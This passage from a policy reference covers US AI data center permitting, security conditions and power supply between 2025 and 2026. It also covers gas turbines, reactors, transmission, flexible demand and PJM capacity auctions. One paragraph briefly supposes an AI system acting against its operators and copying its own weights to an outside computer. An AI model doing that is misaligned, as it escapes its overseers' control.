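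Requiring strong security from every developer would also solve the problem. Each firm would make $800 million and neither would fall behind the other, though both might lose ground to foreign competitors. But this requirement would probably need an act of Congress, and the institute was looking for things a president could do with existing powers. Offering faster permits in exchange for security also gives the companies a reason to support the policy.

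### Biden's order of January 2025

Biden signed his order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), on 14 January, six days before he left office. The institute wrote that the order was "ostensibly designed" on the same premise as its own plan. Ben Della Rocca, who helped write the order, later discussed it with Datta and Fist in the ChinaTalk interview *Energy*.

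Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites where companies could lease land for a data center capable of training frontier AI. The departments were to choose the companies by the end of June 2025, with construction starting by January 2026 and the data centers fully running by the end of 2027. The institute wanted much larger zones and would have included private land.

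To meet this schedule, Biden told agencies to try to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025. They had to assign staff to the NEPA reviews and study the general effects of data centers in advance to shorten the review of each site. The institute complained that this was not a comprehensive plan. The order offered no exemption from NEPA and did not use the Defense Production Act to get turbines.

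The security clause matches the institute's plan most closely. Leases had to require companies to follow cyber, physical and supply-chain security standards that would protect, among other things, their model weights. The Commerce Department would choose the standards with advice from the defense and intelligence agencies. The Defense Department also had a year to write stricter rules, with penalties, for protecting computing hardware at its sites, and the Energy Department was to impose essentially the same rules at its own sites. The institute considered the initial requirements too weak to stop a determined foreign government.

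Biden then added a condition the institute had not asked for. Companies that owned or operated the data centers would have to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, an office within NIST. The agreement would provide for joint research and evaluations of models the companies developed or ran at the site, to assess "national-security or other significant risks."

Biden and the institute disagreed on clean power. Biden required companies to obtain enough new clean power to meet a data center's planned needs hour by hour. Solar panels would not be enough without storage, because data centers also run at night. Gas plants counted as clean only if they captured and stored at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. The institute argued that ordinary gas turbines had to supply much of the power in the near term, and that the clean power rule put companies building in the United States at a disadvantage.

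The order also protected ratepayers. Companies had to pay market rent for the land and cover the cost of environmental reviews, any transmission lines their data centers needed, and the eventual removal of the facilities. When they applied, they had to explain how they would avoid raising other customers' electricity bills. The institute's conditions did not include protection for ratepayers.

The order has 16 criteria for choosing companies and ten terms for their leases, including some on labor standards, the use of American-made chips and spare computing power for startups. This resembles Teles's complaint that lawmakers have loaded agencies with procedure. The institute's plan requires less of companies and offers them more, because it adds loans and priority for turbines. In terms of the two-firm example, Biden demanded more in exchange for the permit and made it less valuable, so a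 company with a suitable private site had little reason to apply. Companies that did apply might not have faced every condition, because the departments had to include the terms only where the law allowed and where they thought it would serve national defense, national security or the public interest.

### Security against theft and safety in the wider sense

The institute's conditions would protect models from outsiders and disloyal staff, making it harder for a foreign government to steal a model's weights or sabotage a data center. Theft and sabotage are part of frontier risk, and binding requirements to prevent them are safety rules as this reference uses the term.

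The institute's standards don't cover what a developer itself does with a model. A developer could meet all of them and still release a model that helps a paying customer make a biological weapon, or train a system that acts against its operators' intentions. Tight limits on access might make it harder for such a system to send its own weights to an outside computer, but the institute did not design them for that purpose.

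Security still matters for these other dangers, because even very good safeguards protect the public only as long as nobody steals the weights. This may be one reason the plan interested people who work on AI safety. In *Compute in America*, a talk at an event held by the safety research group FAR.AI, Datta said the series was about how to build the clusters in the United States and make them secure.

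Biden's evaluation clause covered more than theft. Government experts could have tested a model trained at a federal site for dangerous abilities of any kind. But the order did not set a level of risk at which the company would have to stop, or give the AI Safety Institute power to block a release. The clause also applied only to models that a company developed or used in connection with the leased site.

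### The case for building without conditions

The Abundance Institute's head of AI policy and its energy policy lead took a very different view in March 2025, in response to the Trump administration's request for ideas for an AI plan. In *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, Chilson and Smith (2025) say they want the government to "Build, Baby Build" with every source of energy, and they propose no security conditions for data centers. They note that the views are their own and not necessarily their employer's.

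Their complaint about permits is similar to the Institute for Progress's. They report that the full environmental impact statements agencies finished in 2024 took an average of 3.8 years, with a median of 2.2. They propose new categorical exclusions for expanding the grid, producing energy and putting new reactors on already approved sites. They also want the government to open federal land to all kinds of energy projects, and grid operators to connect new power plants and large customers within a year.

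They oppose conditions on AI developers because they see AI models as general-purpose software, which poses no risk to consumers until someone uses it for a particular purpose. The law, they argue, should therefore deal with harmful uses and leave developers alone. They also propose turning the AI Safety Institute into an "AI Standards Institute" because they believe elected officials should make the controversial decisions.

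Chilson and Smith would also use permits as a reward. They suggest that federal agencies give priority to projects in states with "AI-friendly" regulation, meaning few AI rules, whereas the Institute for Progress would give faster permits to companies that accept a rule.

Their argument is reasonable for many everyday uses of AI, where a court or regulator can act against whoever caused the harm, but it doesn't address the risk of theft. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model and uses it to attack a power grid, an American court can do little to the people responsible, so protection depends mostly on what the developer did beforehand. The case against conditions is stronger for Biden's rules on chips and startups, which have nothing to do with theft and could have slowed construction.

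Anthropic often warns about the dangers of AI, but it did not ask for such conditions in its July 2025 report either. It wanted the government to lease federal land, speed up NEPA reviews and, as a last resort, use the Defense Production Act to make utilities connect important training sites. It recommended cybersecurity requirements for imported grid equipment but not for the data centers themselves. Like the institute, it wanted developers to be free to choose their power sources, but it suggested that they, not ratepayers, should pay for new transmission.

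### The Trump administration's plan and order of July 2025

When Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety in January 2025, he left Biden's infrastructure order in force. In April, the Department of Energy announced 16 sites; Biden had asked for three. On 23 July, three weeks after the deadline for choosing companies, Trump signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which revokes Biden's infrastructure order in one sentence.

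The new order covers far more projects. A data center qualifies if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. Power lines, gas pipelines, power plants and chip factories that serve data centers qualify if their sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if they need more than 100 megawatts, or if they protect national security. Officials can designate other projects, and projects don't have to be on federal land to qualify.

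Qualifying projects can get loans, grants and tax incentives, which Biden's order had not offered. Agencies must look for categorical exclusions that could apply to these projects and create new ones. Federal funding also becomes less likely to trigger a NEPA review, because agencies are to presume that the government doesn't control a project if federal money covers less than half of its cost. A $10 billion data center could therefore take $4.9 billion in federal loans, and the loans alone normally wouldn't require a review.

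Trump's order kept federal land available but dropped Biden's lease terms. It directed the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites after consulting the industry, and allowed the Defense Department to lease land on military bases. The order mentions national security several times, and officials can still write security requirements into a particular lease, but it doesn't oblige them to require anything from the companies.

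The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published the same month, contains more on security. Its infrastructure chapter combines faster permits with a ban on technology from foreign adversaries in the computers, power systems and telecommunications that support AI. It recommends new technical standards for high-security data centers used by the military and intelligence agencies, and it recommends that agencies work with commercial developers to guard against hackers and disloyal employees. The chapter also favors power sources that can run on demand.

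The plan also deals with safety more broadly. The White House warned that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and other weapons. It gave the job of evaluating these models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, much as Chilson and Smith had suggested. The center would work "in partnership with" the developers. Unlike the Special Compute Zones proposal, the plan supports research on how models work internally and how to control them.

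These are recommendations to federal agencies, and none of them is a condition for a permit. The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that the plan is not formally binding, unlike the orders Trump signed alongside it. A developer that declined to have its model tested would still get its categorical exclusion.

Reactions depended on which part of the plan people cared about. FedScoop's *Energy agenda for Trump AI plan* emphasized the plan's cuts to environmental protection. The head of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for policies to reduce AI's dangers, told TechTarget that the plan was a "coherent and comprehensive roadmap" for developing safe AI. The administration had consulted several safety groups while writing it. At least one safety organization was content with a plan that sped up construction and kept testing voluntary, although its praise seems to have been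 more about chips, export controls and security than about permits.

The table compares the main conditions in the four documents. The Special Compute Zones column comes first because it sets out the original exchange, though the institute published the full plan after Biden's order.

| Condition | Special Compute Zones | Biden's order, January 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
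|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security against theft | Asked for: protection against foreign governments | Adopted for federal sites, at a level the institute thought too low | Weakened: standards for military and intelligence data centers, help for other developers | Dropped |
| Model evaluation | Not asked for | Adopted: agreement with the AI Safety Institute | Weakened: evaluations in partnership with developers | Dropped |
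| Clean power | Opposed as a requirement | Adopted: new clean power for every hour of use | Dropped | Dropped |
| Cost to ratepayers | Not asked for | Adopted: companies pay for lines and other costs | Weakened: affordable power as a general aim | Dropped |

The institute had asked Trump for a new order that would fix the flaws in Biden's. Trump's order granted part of the request, including new NEPA exclusions, federal financing and provisions allowing gas power. It did not use the Defense Production Act, and it left out the security requirements that companies were supposed to meet in exchange for these benefits. A company could now get the benefits whether or not it spent money on security. In the two-firm example, both firms are in the same position as at the start, but with permits.

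Biden's conditions had little time to take effect. They would have bound a company only once it signed a lease, and a signed lease might have kept its terms even after a new president revoked the order. A law would have been even harder to undo, since only Congress could have repealed it.

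## 2025 to 2026: Gas, nuclear, transmission and flexible demand

Faster permitting helps a developer only if the permit is causing the delay. Trump's July 2025 order promised faster permits for almost every power plant and power line that serves a large data center, but in 2026 many developers were waiting for a gas turbine or a grid connection instead. How much permitting reform can help AI depends on where the electricity comes from.

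Members of the abundance movement favor different energy sources. Klein and Thompson want solar, wind, nuclear and geothermal power. The Institute for Progress accepts gas for the next few years and wants the government to help finance new kinds of reactors and geothermal wells. The Niskanen Center has long worked on transmission, and Chilson and Smith would accept any energy source. Flexible demand, in which a data center uses less grid power during the few hours when the grid is strained, also has backers outside the movement, including Google and the chipmaker Nvidia.

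### Gas plants on the grid

A gas turbine burns natural gas and uses the hot, expanding exhaust to spin a generator. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust to boil water and runs a second turbine on the steam, so it gets more electricity from the same fuel. Both work at night and in still weather, which suits a data center. Only a few companies can build the most efficient turbines, as the energy consultant Mark Nelson told Fortune.

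Those companies have sold years of production in advance. GE Vernova, the largest, reported that its orders and reserved production slots grew from 62 to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. The total was 116 GW by the end of June 2026, and the company was taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). GE Vernova expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian report on the company's third quarter.

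GE Vernova can make about 20 GW of turbines a year, so 116 GW is almost six years of work. It plans to reach 30 GW a year in 2030, which would shorten the queue. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) quotes an analyst who thinks the expansion depends on customers turning reservations into firm orders. In the second quarter the company shipped 3 GW and signed agreements for 20 GW. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW and a wait of about three years, and Mitsubishi had a backlog of somewhat over 30 GW. These figures are worldwide, and data center operators make up about a fifth of GE Vernova's gas customers. New suppliers may help a little. ServerNews also reported that Doosan, a South Korean company, had overtaken Siemens Energy in American turbine orders.

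A shortage of gas turbines has raised prices. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be nearly 50% higher than in 2025. Even before that, the head of NextEra, a large power company, said a new gas plant cost about $2,400 per kilowatt, three times the 2022 figure. A data center owner can absorb the higher prices more easily than a utility because electricity is a small part of its costs. The chief executive of Siemens Energy said that so much turbine capacity had gone to data centers and the United States that other buyers were postponing their decisions.

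A gas plant also needs an air permit, usually from a state agency. The Clean Air Act gives the agency one year to decide on a complete application from a large new source of pollution, so a developer whose turbine won't arrive until 2031 would gain little from a decision in six months. Permit disputes can delay a pipeline for years. The Mountain Valley Pipeline, from West Virginia to Virginia, began construction in 2018 and opened in 2024, after courts had repeatedly thrown out its permits and Congress had ordered agencies to approve it. A region without enough pipeline capacity could gain from permitting reform, but it would still have to wait for turbines.

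### Gas plants at the data center

Developers who can't wait put smaller generators next to the data center. Many choose aeroderivative turbines, which manufacturers adapt from jet engines. GE Vernova took orders for 61 of these and 52 heavy-duty turbines in the second quarter of 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Others buy piston engines or fuel cells. Rented generators can supply power within months, while larger permanent plants take two years or more.

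This speed costs money. The pipeline company Williams agreed in 2025 to build about 400 megawatts of gas power for Meta in Ohio for roughly $1.6 billion, or $4,000 per kilowatt. Small turbines also burn more fuel per unit of electricity, and a site without a grid connection needs spare generators in case some break down. Companies pay these costs because a year's delay would cost them even more, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate.

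On-site generation avoids the queue for a grid connection, so the air permit can become the slowest step. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had its first Memphis data center running within months in 2024, partly on mobile gas turbines. It ran the turbines before it had an air permit, on the theory that temporary ones didn't need one. Residents and environmental groups objected. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025. ServerNews reported that the company, now SpaceXAI, later faced a possible $6.1 million fine over the construction of a data center in Mississippi and a new court case over gas turbines.

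Amending NEPA would not affect these disputes, because Congress exempted decisions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA in 1974. A reformer who wants faster air permits has to change the Clean Air Act or give state agencies more staff. Changing the act would be harder to defend, since Thompson praised it for regulating an outcome.

### Restarted and new reactors

The quickest way to get more nuclear power is to reopen a reactor that closed recently. Three American projects are trying to do this:

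| Reactor | Size | Closed | Main backer of the restart | Planned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 800 MW | 2022 | Federal loan of $1.5 billion | End of 2025, which it missed |
| Crane (formerly Three Mile Island 1), Pennsylvania | 835 MW | 2019 | Microsoft, which will buy the power | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | 2020 | Google, which will buy most of the power | 2029 |

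Constellation estimated that restarting its Crane reactor would cost $1.6 billion. At about $1,900 per kilowatt, that is less than a new gas plant costs. But the three reactors together would supply only 2.25 GW, less than half of what one 5 GW site would need, and most other closed reactors are too far dismantled to restart.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, had never approved a restart like this before Palisades. It gave its main approvals in the summer of 2025, but the owner, Holtec, still had to repair the steam generators, which use the reactor's heat to make steam, before the plant could restart.

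Building new reactors is much harder. Georgia's Vogtle plant added two, which opened in 2023 and 2024. Its owners applied for a license in 2008 and received it in 2012, and construction took more than eleven years. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt during construction. The project cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW, or about $16,000 per kilowatt.

Reformers reply that regulation raises construction costs as well as delaying the start of work, because safety requirements shape the design and every change on site needs checking. Congress acted on this complaint in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to work more efficiently. Trump followed in May 2025, ordering the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation standards.

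NRC reviews have already become faster. Bill Gates's company TerraPower is building a 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming, and NRC staff finished the main safety review in December 2025, about a year and a half after accepting the application. However, in 2022 TerraPower had delayed the reactor's opening by at least two years because it needs a special fuel that only Russia sold commercially. The first reactors backed by Google and Amazon are due around 2030 or later. For most of these projects, financing is a harder problem than licensing, as it was for NuScale and its Utah customers. Licensing reform will matter more once a company wants to build ten reactors of the same design.

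### Solar panels with batteries

Solar panels take less time to install than almost any other large source of power, but a data center also runs at night. Suppose that one needs a constant gigawatt, and that panels in a sunny place produce a quarter of their rated power on average:

1 GW ÷ 0.25 = 4 GW of panels

1 GW × 16 hours without useful sun = 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries

At six acres per megawatt, the panels would cover 24,000 acres, or about 37 square miles. Getting through a week of cloudy weather would require more panels and batteries, or backup gas generators.

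Most designs therefore keep some gas. Baranko and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a data center off the grid could get 44% of its electricity from solar at an average cost of $93 per megawatt-hour, against $86 for gas alone. Raising the solar share to 90% brought the cost to $109. They thought developers could build such a system in about two years. Gas turbines have since become much more expensive, which makes solar more competitive, but Congress has also cut the tax credits for solar power.

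Land and local approval are the main obstacles for an off-grid solar site. Few counties have 37 square miles of flat, empty land that owners will sell and neighbors will let a company cover with panels. A solar farm that sells to the grid can be much smaller and farther from the data center, but it needs a grid connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical power project finished in 2023 had taken about five years from its connection request to operation. NEPA is a serious constraint mainly in the West, where developers want to use federal land.

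### Transmission and the Grain Belt Express

A long-distance transmission line lets a data center use wind or solar power from several states away. It also lets regions share spare generating capacity, because their demand rarely peaks in the same hour. The Institute for Progress put the average time to build a line at ten years, so one proposed today will not be ready for a data center that opens in 2028.

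The Grain Belt Express shows how long it can take to get state approval for a transmission line. Its first developer proposed the line around 2010. It would carry 5 GW, mostly wind and solar power, about 800 miles from Kansas to the edge of Indiana, at a cost of roughly $11 billion. Kansas approved it in 2011. Missouri's regulators rejected it several times before approving it in 2019, after the state's supreme court ruled that they had misapplied the law. Illinois approved it in 2023, but an appeals court overturned that decision the next year. Farmers who don't want towers on their land have fought the project throughout.

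In November 2024 the Department of Energy conditionally agreed to guarantee up to $4.9 billion in loans for the first part of the line. It canceled the guarantee on 23 July 2025, the same day Trump signed the order that offered federal loans to power lines serving data centers. The department said the project was unlikely to meet the conditions and didn't need federal support. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who opposed the line, had asked Trump to stop it. Invenergy, the line's current owner, said it would continue with private money.

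Permits are more clearly the main obstacle for transmission than for any other option, but states issue most of them. A shorter federal review would have done little for the Grain Belt Express in Missouri. It would have helped if a federal agency could approve an interstate line over a state's objection, as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can for gas pipelines. Congress took up both transmission and pipelines in BAAJA. Financing is the other obstacle, and the canceled guarantee made it worse.

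### How much the existing grid could take

Utilities build enough plants and lines to meet the highest demand of the year, and much of that equipment stands idle the rest of the time. A customer that can cut its use during peak hours could connect without forcing the utility to build more. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Duke University, estimates how many such customers the grid could take.

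They collected hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regional grids that serve 95% of the country's peak load. Demand on these grids averaged only 53% of its peak. They assumed that the most each grid could supply in summer or winter was its highest demand in that season over the nine years. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any demand above the seasonal limit as electricity the new customers would have to give up. They increased the new load until the average annual loss reached a chosen share of what the new customers could have used in a year.

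| Electricity given up in a year | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of one cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

A 100-megawatt data center that runs constantly uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. It has to give up 0.25% of that, or 2,190 megawatt-hours:

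2,190 megawatt-hours ÷ 100 megawatts = 21.9 hours of complete shutdown

The data center could also run at half power for about 44 hours, or at seven-eighths power for 175 hours. In the Duke results, the cuts total 85 hours on average, so a typical cut is about a quarter of the data center's power. The new customers keep at least half their power in 88% of the affected hours.

This looks like a very good deal for the developer. For the $10 billion data center that Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled, 0.25% of the value is $25 million, and a year's delay costs more than 20 times as much. The comparison is rough, since a badly timed cut could interrupt a training run or drive away customers, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error.

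The estimate depends on some generous assumptions. Norris and colleagues ignored transmission limits, so a plant could serve a data center anywhere in its region. They also ignored the time plants need to start up or change their output, and assumed that enough plants would be available whenever demand approached its old peak. However, they left out the reserve capacity that utilities keep above past peaks, which lowered the estimate. They did not conclude that the country could stop building. Norris (2025) told a House subcommittee that flexibility can provide time for slower investments such as transmission and clean power plants that run around the clock.

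### Later tests of the Duke estimate

*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, November 2026) tested the idea with an hour-by-hour model of how American power plants run. The researchers, two of them at EPRI, kept the 2024 fleet of plants and batteries fixed, added between 10 and 150 GW of constant new load, and let the model put that load wherever it would require the smallest cuts.

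The yearly totals were close to Duke's. The grid could take 10 GW of new load with no cuts, 50 GW with yearly cuts of less than 0.1%, and 150 GW with about 1.5%. But at 50 GW, 14 of the 16 regions needed the new customers to give up more than 90% of their power in at least one hour of the year. By comparison, one working AI data center has demonstrated a 25% cut for three hours.

This is consistent with Duke's finding that most cuts are shallow. In the new model, with 100 GW added, the average customer faces 146 hours of cuts and loses more than half its power in 26 of them, or about 18%, compared with 12% in the Duke study. But even with just two hours near zero, a data center has to shut down or own enough backup power to run everything. A contract to give up "0.25% a year" doesn't limit how deep each cut can be, so Johnson and colleagues want contracts to specify the depth, number and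 length of the cuts.

Location causes a second problem. Johnson and colleagues compared a model's best locations for 49 GW of data centers with the locations developers have announced. About 13 GW is planned for the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, while the model would put less than 4 GW there. Without new plants, data centers in that region would face more than 550 hours of cuts a year. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) criticizes headroom estimates in general for showing how much flexible load fits under today's peaks but not where on the network flexibility is needed.

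An industry group that Google, Nvidia and the software company Emerald AI launched in September 2026 claims that flexible operation could fit roughly 100 GW onto the existing grid. Johnson and colleagues think the practical figure is about half that, and lower still where developers want to build. They call their own results upper bounds because, like Duke, they leave out bottlenecks within each region. But they also assume that no region had spare reserves in 2024, so a region that did have some could take more than they estimate.

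Backup power makes deep cuts in grid power much cheaper. In a one-year case study, *Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections* (2026) found that selecting which computing jobs lose power lowered the cost of cuts by 12% compared with simple priority tiers. Adding on-site generation and storage lowered it by a further 90%. Many data centers already own emergency diesel generators, but the Nicholas Institute, which published the Duke study, notes concern that these would run more often. Batteries avoid the generators' local pollution. Gas turbines would put the developer back on the same manufacturers' waiting lists.

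### Who has to approve flexible connections

The obstacle to flexible demand is how utilities study new customers, and environmental permits have almost nothing to do with it. Utilities usually assume a new customer will draw full power when the grid is most strained that year, and then require upgrades to meet that demand. Changing this takes new interconnection rules and contracts, which FERC, regional grid operators and state regulators have to agree on.

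In October 2025 Energy Secretary Wright told FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads. In June 2026 FERC instead ordered regional grid operators to reform their own rules. Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that this was less than the administration had wanted. The law firm Willkie (2026) expected little immediate effect on data centers but more standardized procedures eventually.

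The grid operators are moving at different speeds. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid on the central plains, won approval for a fast track for large loads in January 2026 (FERC, 2026). It later won approval for "non-firm" service, which lets it cut a customer's supply when the grid is short of power. PJM Interconnection, the largest operator, whose territory includes northern Virginia's data centers, proposed to cut off large loads that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed studying new power plants and new large loads together in one year (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

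### Wind, solar and the split among advocates

The administration made wind and solar harder to build while speeding up permits for data centers. On his first day in office, Trump suspended federal approvals for wind projects, and a federal judge struck the suspension down in December 2025. In July 2025 the Interior Department began requiring its top officials to sign off on almost every decision about a wind or solar project, including routine consultations for projects on private land. It also stopped work on offshore wind farms that already had permits, one of them about 80% complete, until courts let construction resume. A tax law Congress passed in July 2025 required wind and solar projects to begin construction by July 2026 or start operating by the end of 2027 to keep their main tax credits, while batteries and nuclear plants kept theirs for longer.

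These actions conflict with what both camps in the abundance movement want. Chilson and Smith, who are neutral between fuels, want federal land open to wind and solar too, and Klein and Thompson want mainly clean power. But the camps divide over what to do next. People who are neutral between fuels can support a law that speeds up gas pipelines even if officials keep obstructing wind farms, because to them more power of any kind is a gain. Those who want reform for the sake of the climate have reason to oppose such a law until it also limits officials' power to withhold or cancel permits.

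In Johnson and colleagues' model, when companies could build new plants to serve 25 GW of new load, the cheapest mix was 11.3 GW of solar, 7.5 GW of gas and hardly any wind. Beyond 50 GW, the additions were increasingly gas. Treating fuels equally would therefore still produce a lot of gas plants, at least under the tax law of 2025.

But if the country serves the new load without building new plants, it burns more coal and runs its older gas plants harder, which also raises emissions. Allowing new plants cut the carbon dioxide from each unit of additional electricity by up to 24%, though each unit still emitted more than the existing grid's average. The climate wing of the movement can use this result against environmentalists who want to block new gas plants, but only where the alternative is more coal rather than fewer data centers.

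### Where permits are the constraint

| Option | Time to first power | What usually holds it up | What permitting reform could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant on the grid | Three to five years for the turbine alone | Equipment | Little, except for pipelines |
| Gas plant on site | Months to about three years | Equipment, air permits | Something, but through air rules and not NEPA |
| Restarted reactor | Three to four years | Repairs and licensing | Little, since few reactors are left |
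| New reactor | 2030 or later | Finance, construction skills, fuel | More once companies repeat a design |
| Solar with batteries | About two years on site, longer on the grid | Land, interconnection, federal obstruction | A good deal on federal land |
| Long-distance line | About ten years | State permits, landowners, finance | A great deal, if it covers state approval |
| Flexible demand | As soon as the local connection is ready | Interconnection rules | Almost nothing |

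The options that could help before 2030 are mostly those least affected by environmental permitting. Permitting reform would help transmission most, but new lines will arrive too late for the data centers now under construction. This weakens the claim that the AI race makes a new environmental review law urgent, but not the older abundance case for one. The country will need more lines in the 2030s regardless of AI, and a late start would hurt the slowest projects most.

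Labor constrains nearly all of these options because power plants, substations and data centers compete for the same electricians, and changing NEPA will not increase the number of electricians.

### What companies had built by late 2026

Data centers still ran mostly on the ordinary grid. Smith and colleagues' figures imply that American data centers used about 42 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, equivalent to an extra constant draw of nearly 5 GW. Developers added about 53 GW of generating and storage capacity to the grid in 2025, according to the federal Energy Information Administration. For 2026 they planned about 86 GW, including 43 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 12 GW of wind and 6 GW of gas. These are maximum outputs, and a solar farm produces far less electricity over a year than a gas plant of the same capacity. Most of the new capacity was not built for data centers, though technology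 companies are among the largest buyers of wind and solar power.

Companies have built fewer plants specifically for data centers, and most of those burn gas. They include xAI's turbines around Memphis and a roughly 360-megawatt plant at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Entergy's three plants for Meta in Louisiana will total about 2,300 megawatts, but the first won't open until 2028.

So far, technology companies get their nuclear power from reactors that were already running. Amazon agreed in 2025 to buy up to 1.9 GW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which has operated since the 1980s. Contracts like this can keep an old reactor open, but they add no power to the grid, and the plant's former customers have to get their electricity elsewhere.

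## 2025 to 2026: Who pays for the power

When Amazon buys the output of an old reactor, other customers have to compete for the power that remains, and their bills can rise. A data center can also lower bills, because it helps pay for plants and power lines that would otherwise stand partly idle. Whether bills rise or fall depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and what the data center pays.

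### How a new customer changes rates

State commissions set the rates of most private utilities. A commission estimates what the utility must spend in a year on fuel, staff and purchased power. It adds the yearly cost of the utility's plants and lines, including a profit for the investors who financed them. Then it splits the total among households, businesses and industry. Each group's average rate is its share of the total divided by the electricity it uses.

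Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1,000 million a year for plants and wires, sells 20 TWh and charges everyone the same rate. Leaving out fuel, it has to charge:

$1,000 million ÷ 20 TWh = 5 cents per kilowatt-hour

A data center opens and uses 5 TWh a year. If the existing plants and wires can serve it, the same costs are spread over more sales:

$1,000 million ÷ 25 TWh = 4 cents per kilowatt-hour

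A household that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year saves $105. But if the utility has to build a new plant and a new line, which together cost another $400 million a year, the rate goes up:

$1,400 million ÷ 25 TWh = 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour

The household now pays $63 a year more than before the data center opened. If serving the data center added exactly $250 million a year in costs, or 5 cents for each kilowatt-hour it uses, rates would stay the same. If it added less, everyone's rate would fall. These numbers are invented, and the result changes if the data center pays a different rate from everyone else. If it covers the whole $400 million but pays nothing toward the older plants and wires, other customers still pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

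### Energy, reserve capacity and wires

In practice a data center affects other people's bills through three separate costs.

The first is the wholesale price of energy. A regional grid operator calls on the cheapest power plants first and pays all of them the price of the most expensive one it needs. Suppose customers need 100 GW in a certain hour and the last plant charges $40 per megawatt-hour. If data centers add 2 GW and the operator has to call on a $45 plant, the other customers' power costs $500,000 more for that hour. Utilities that own plants or have long-term contracts avoid some of this increase. Fuel prices also have a large effect on the wholesale price. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026), a study of what moves American electricity prices, projects that growing gas exports will expose the country more to international prices between 2026 and 2030.

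Reserve capacity is the second cost. In PJM's region, which stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, power plants also earn money for promising to be available when the grid is most strained. PJM normally buys these promises three years ahead, in an auction based on its forecast of peak demand. Every plant it selects in an area gets the same price. A forecast of new data centers can therefore raise payments to decades-old plants before the data centers exist.

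The third is long transmission lines, whose cost usually falls on customers across a region under rules meant to match costs to benefits. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state agency that represents household customers, objects in *OPC complaint challenges PJM cost rules* to how PJM divided the cost of $22 billion in transmission projects. PJM assigned $2 billion of this to Maryland, although the agency says that data centers, mostly in other states, created the need. It expects the charges to add $1.6 billion to Maryland homeowners' bills over ten years, according to Energy Connects' *AI Push to Add $1.6 Billion to Maryland Power Bills, State Says* (2026). In another filing, the agency pointed out that PJM expected peak demand at Baltimore's utility to fall between 2024 and 2030.

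### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM states its capacity price in dollars per megawatt per day. In July 2026 it bought 138,318 megawatts for the year that starts in June 2028, at $325:

138,318 megawatts × $325 × 365 days = $16.4 billion

| Year of delivery, from June | Auction held | Price per megawatt-day | Price times amount bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | December 2022 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
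| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

These figures come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The totals are higher than what customers pay, because utilities with their own plants or long-term contracts are not exposed to the auction price. Data centers were only one reason for the ninefold jump in 2024. In that auction, PJM also began using a stricter method of counting how much each plant can contribute, and most of Virginia's demand rejoined.

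The last three prices were all at or near a cap that PJM adopted after an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that the December 2025 auction would have cost $9.9 billion more without the cap, Utility Dive reported. But PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment in new plants. Even at these prices, the July 2026 auction attracted only 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades. PJM ended up 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, the second shortfall in a row. PJM would therefore have less in reserve if several plants failed at once in 2028, though blackouts aren't certain.

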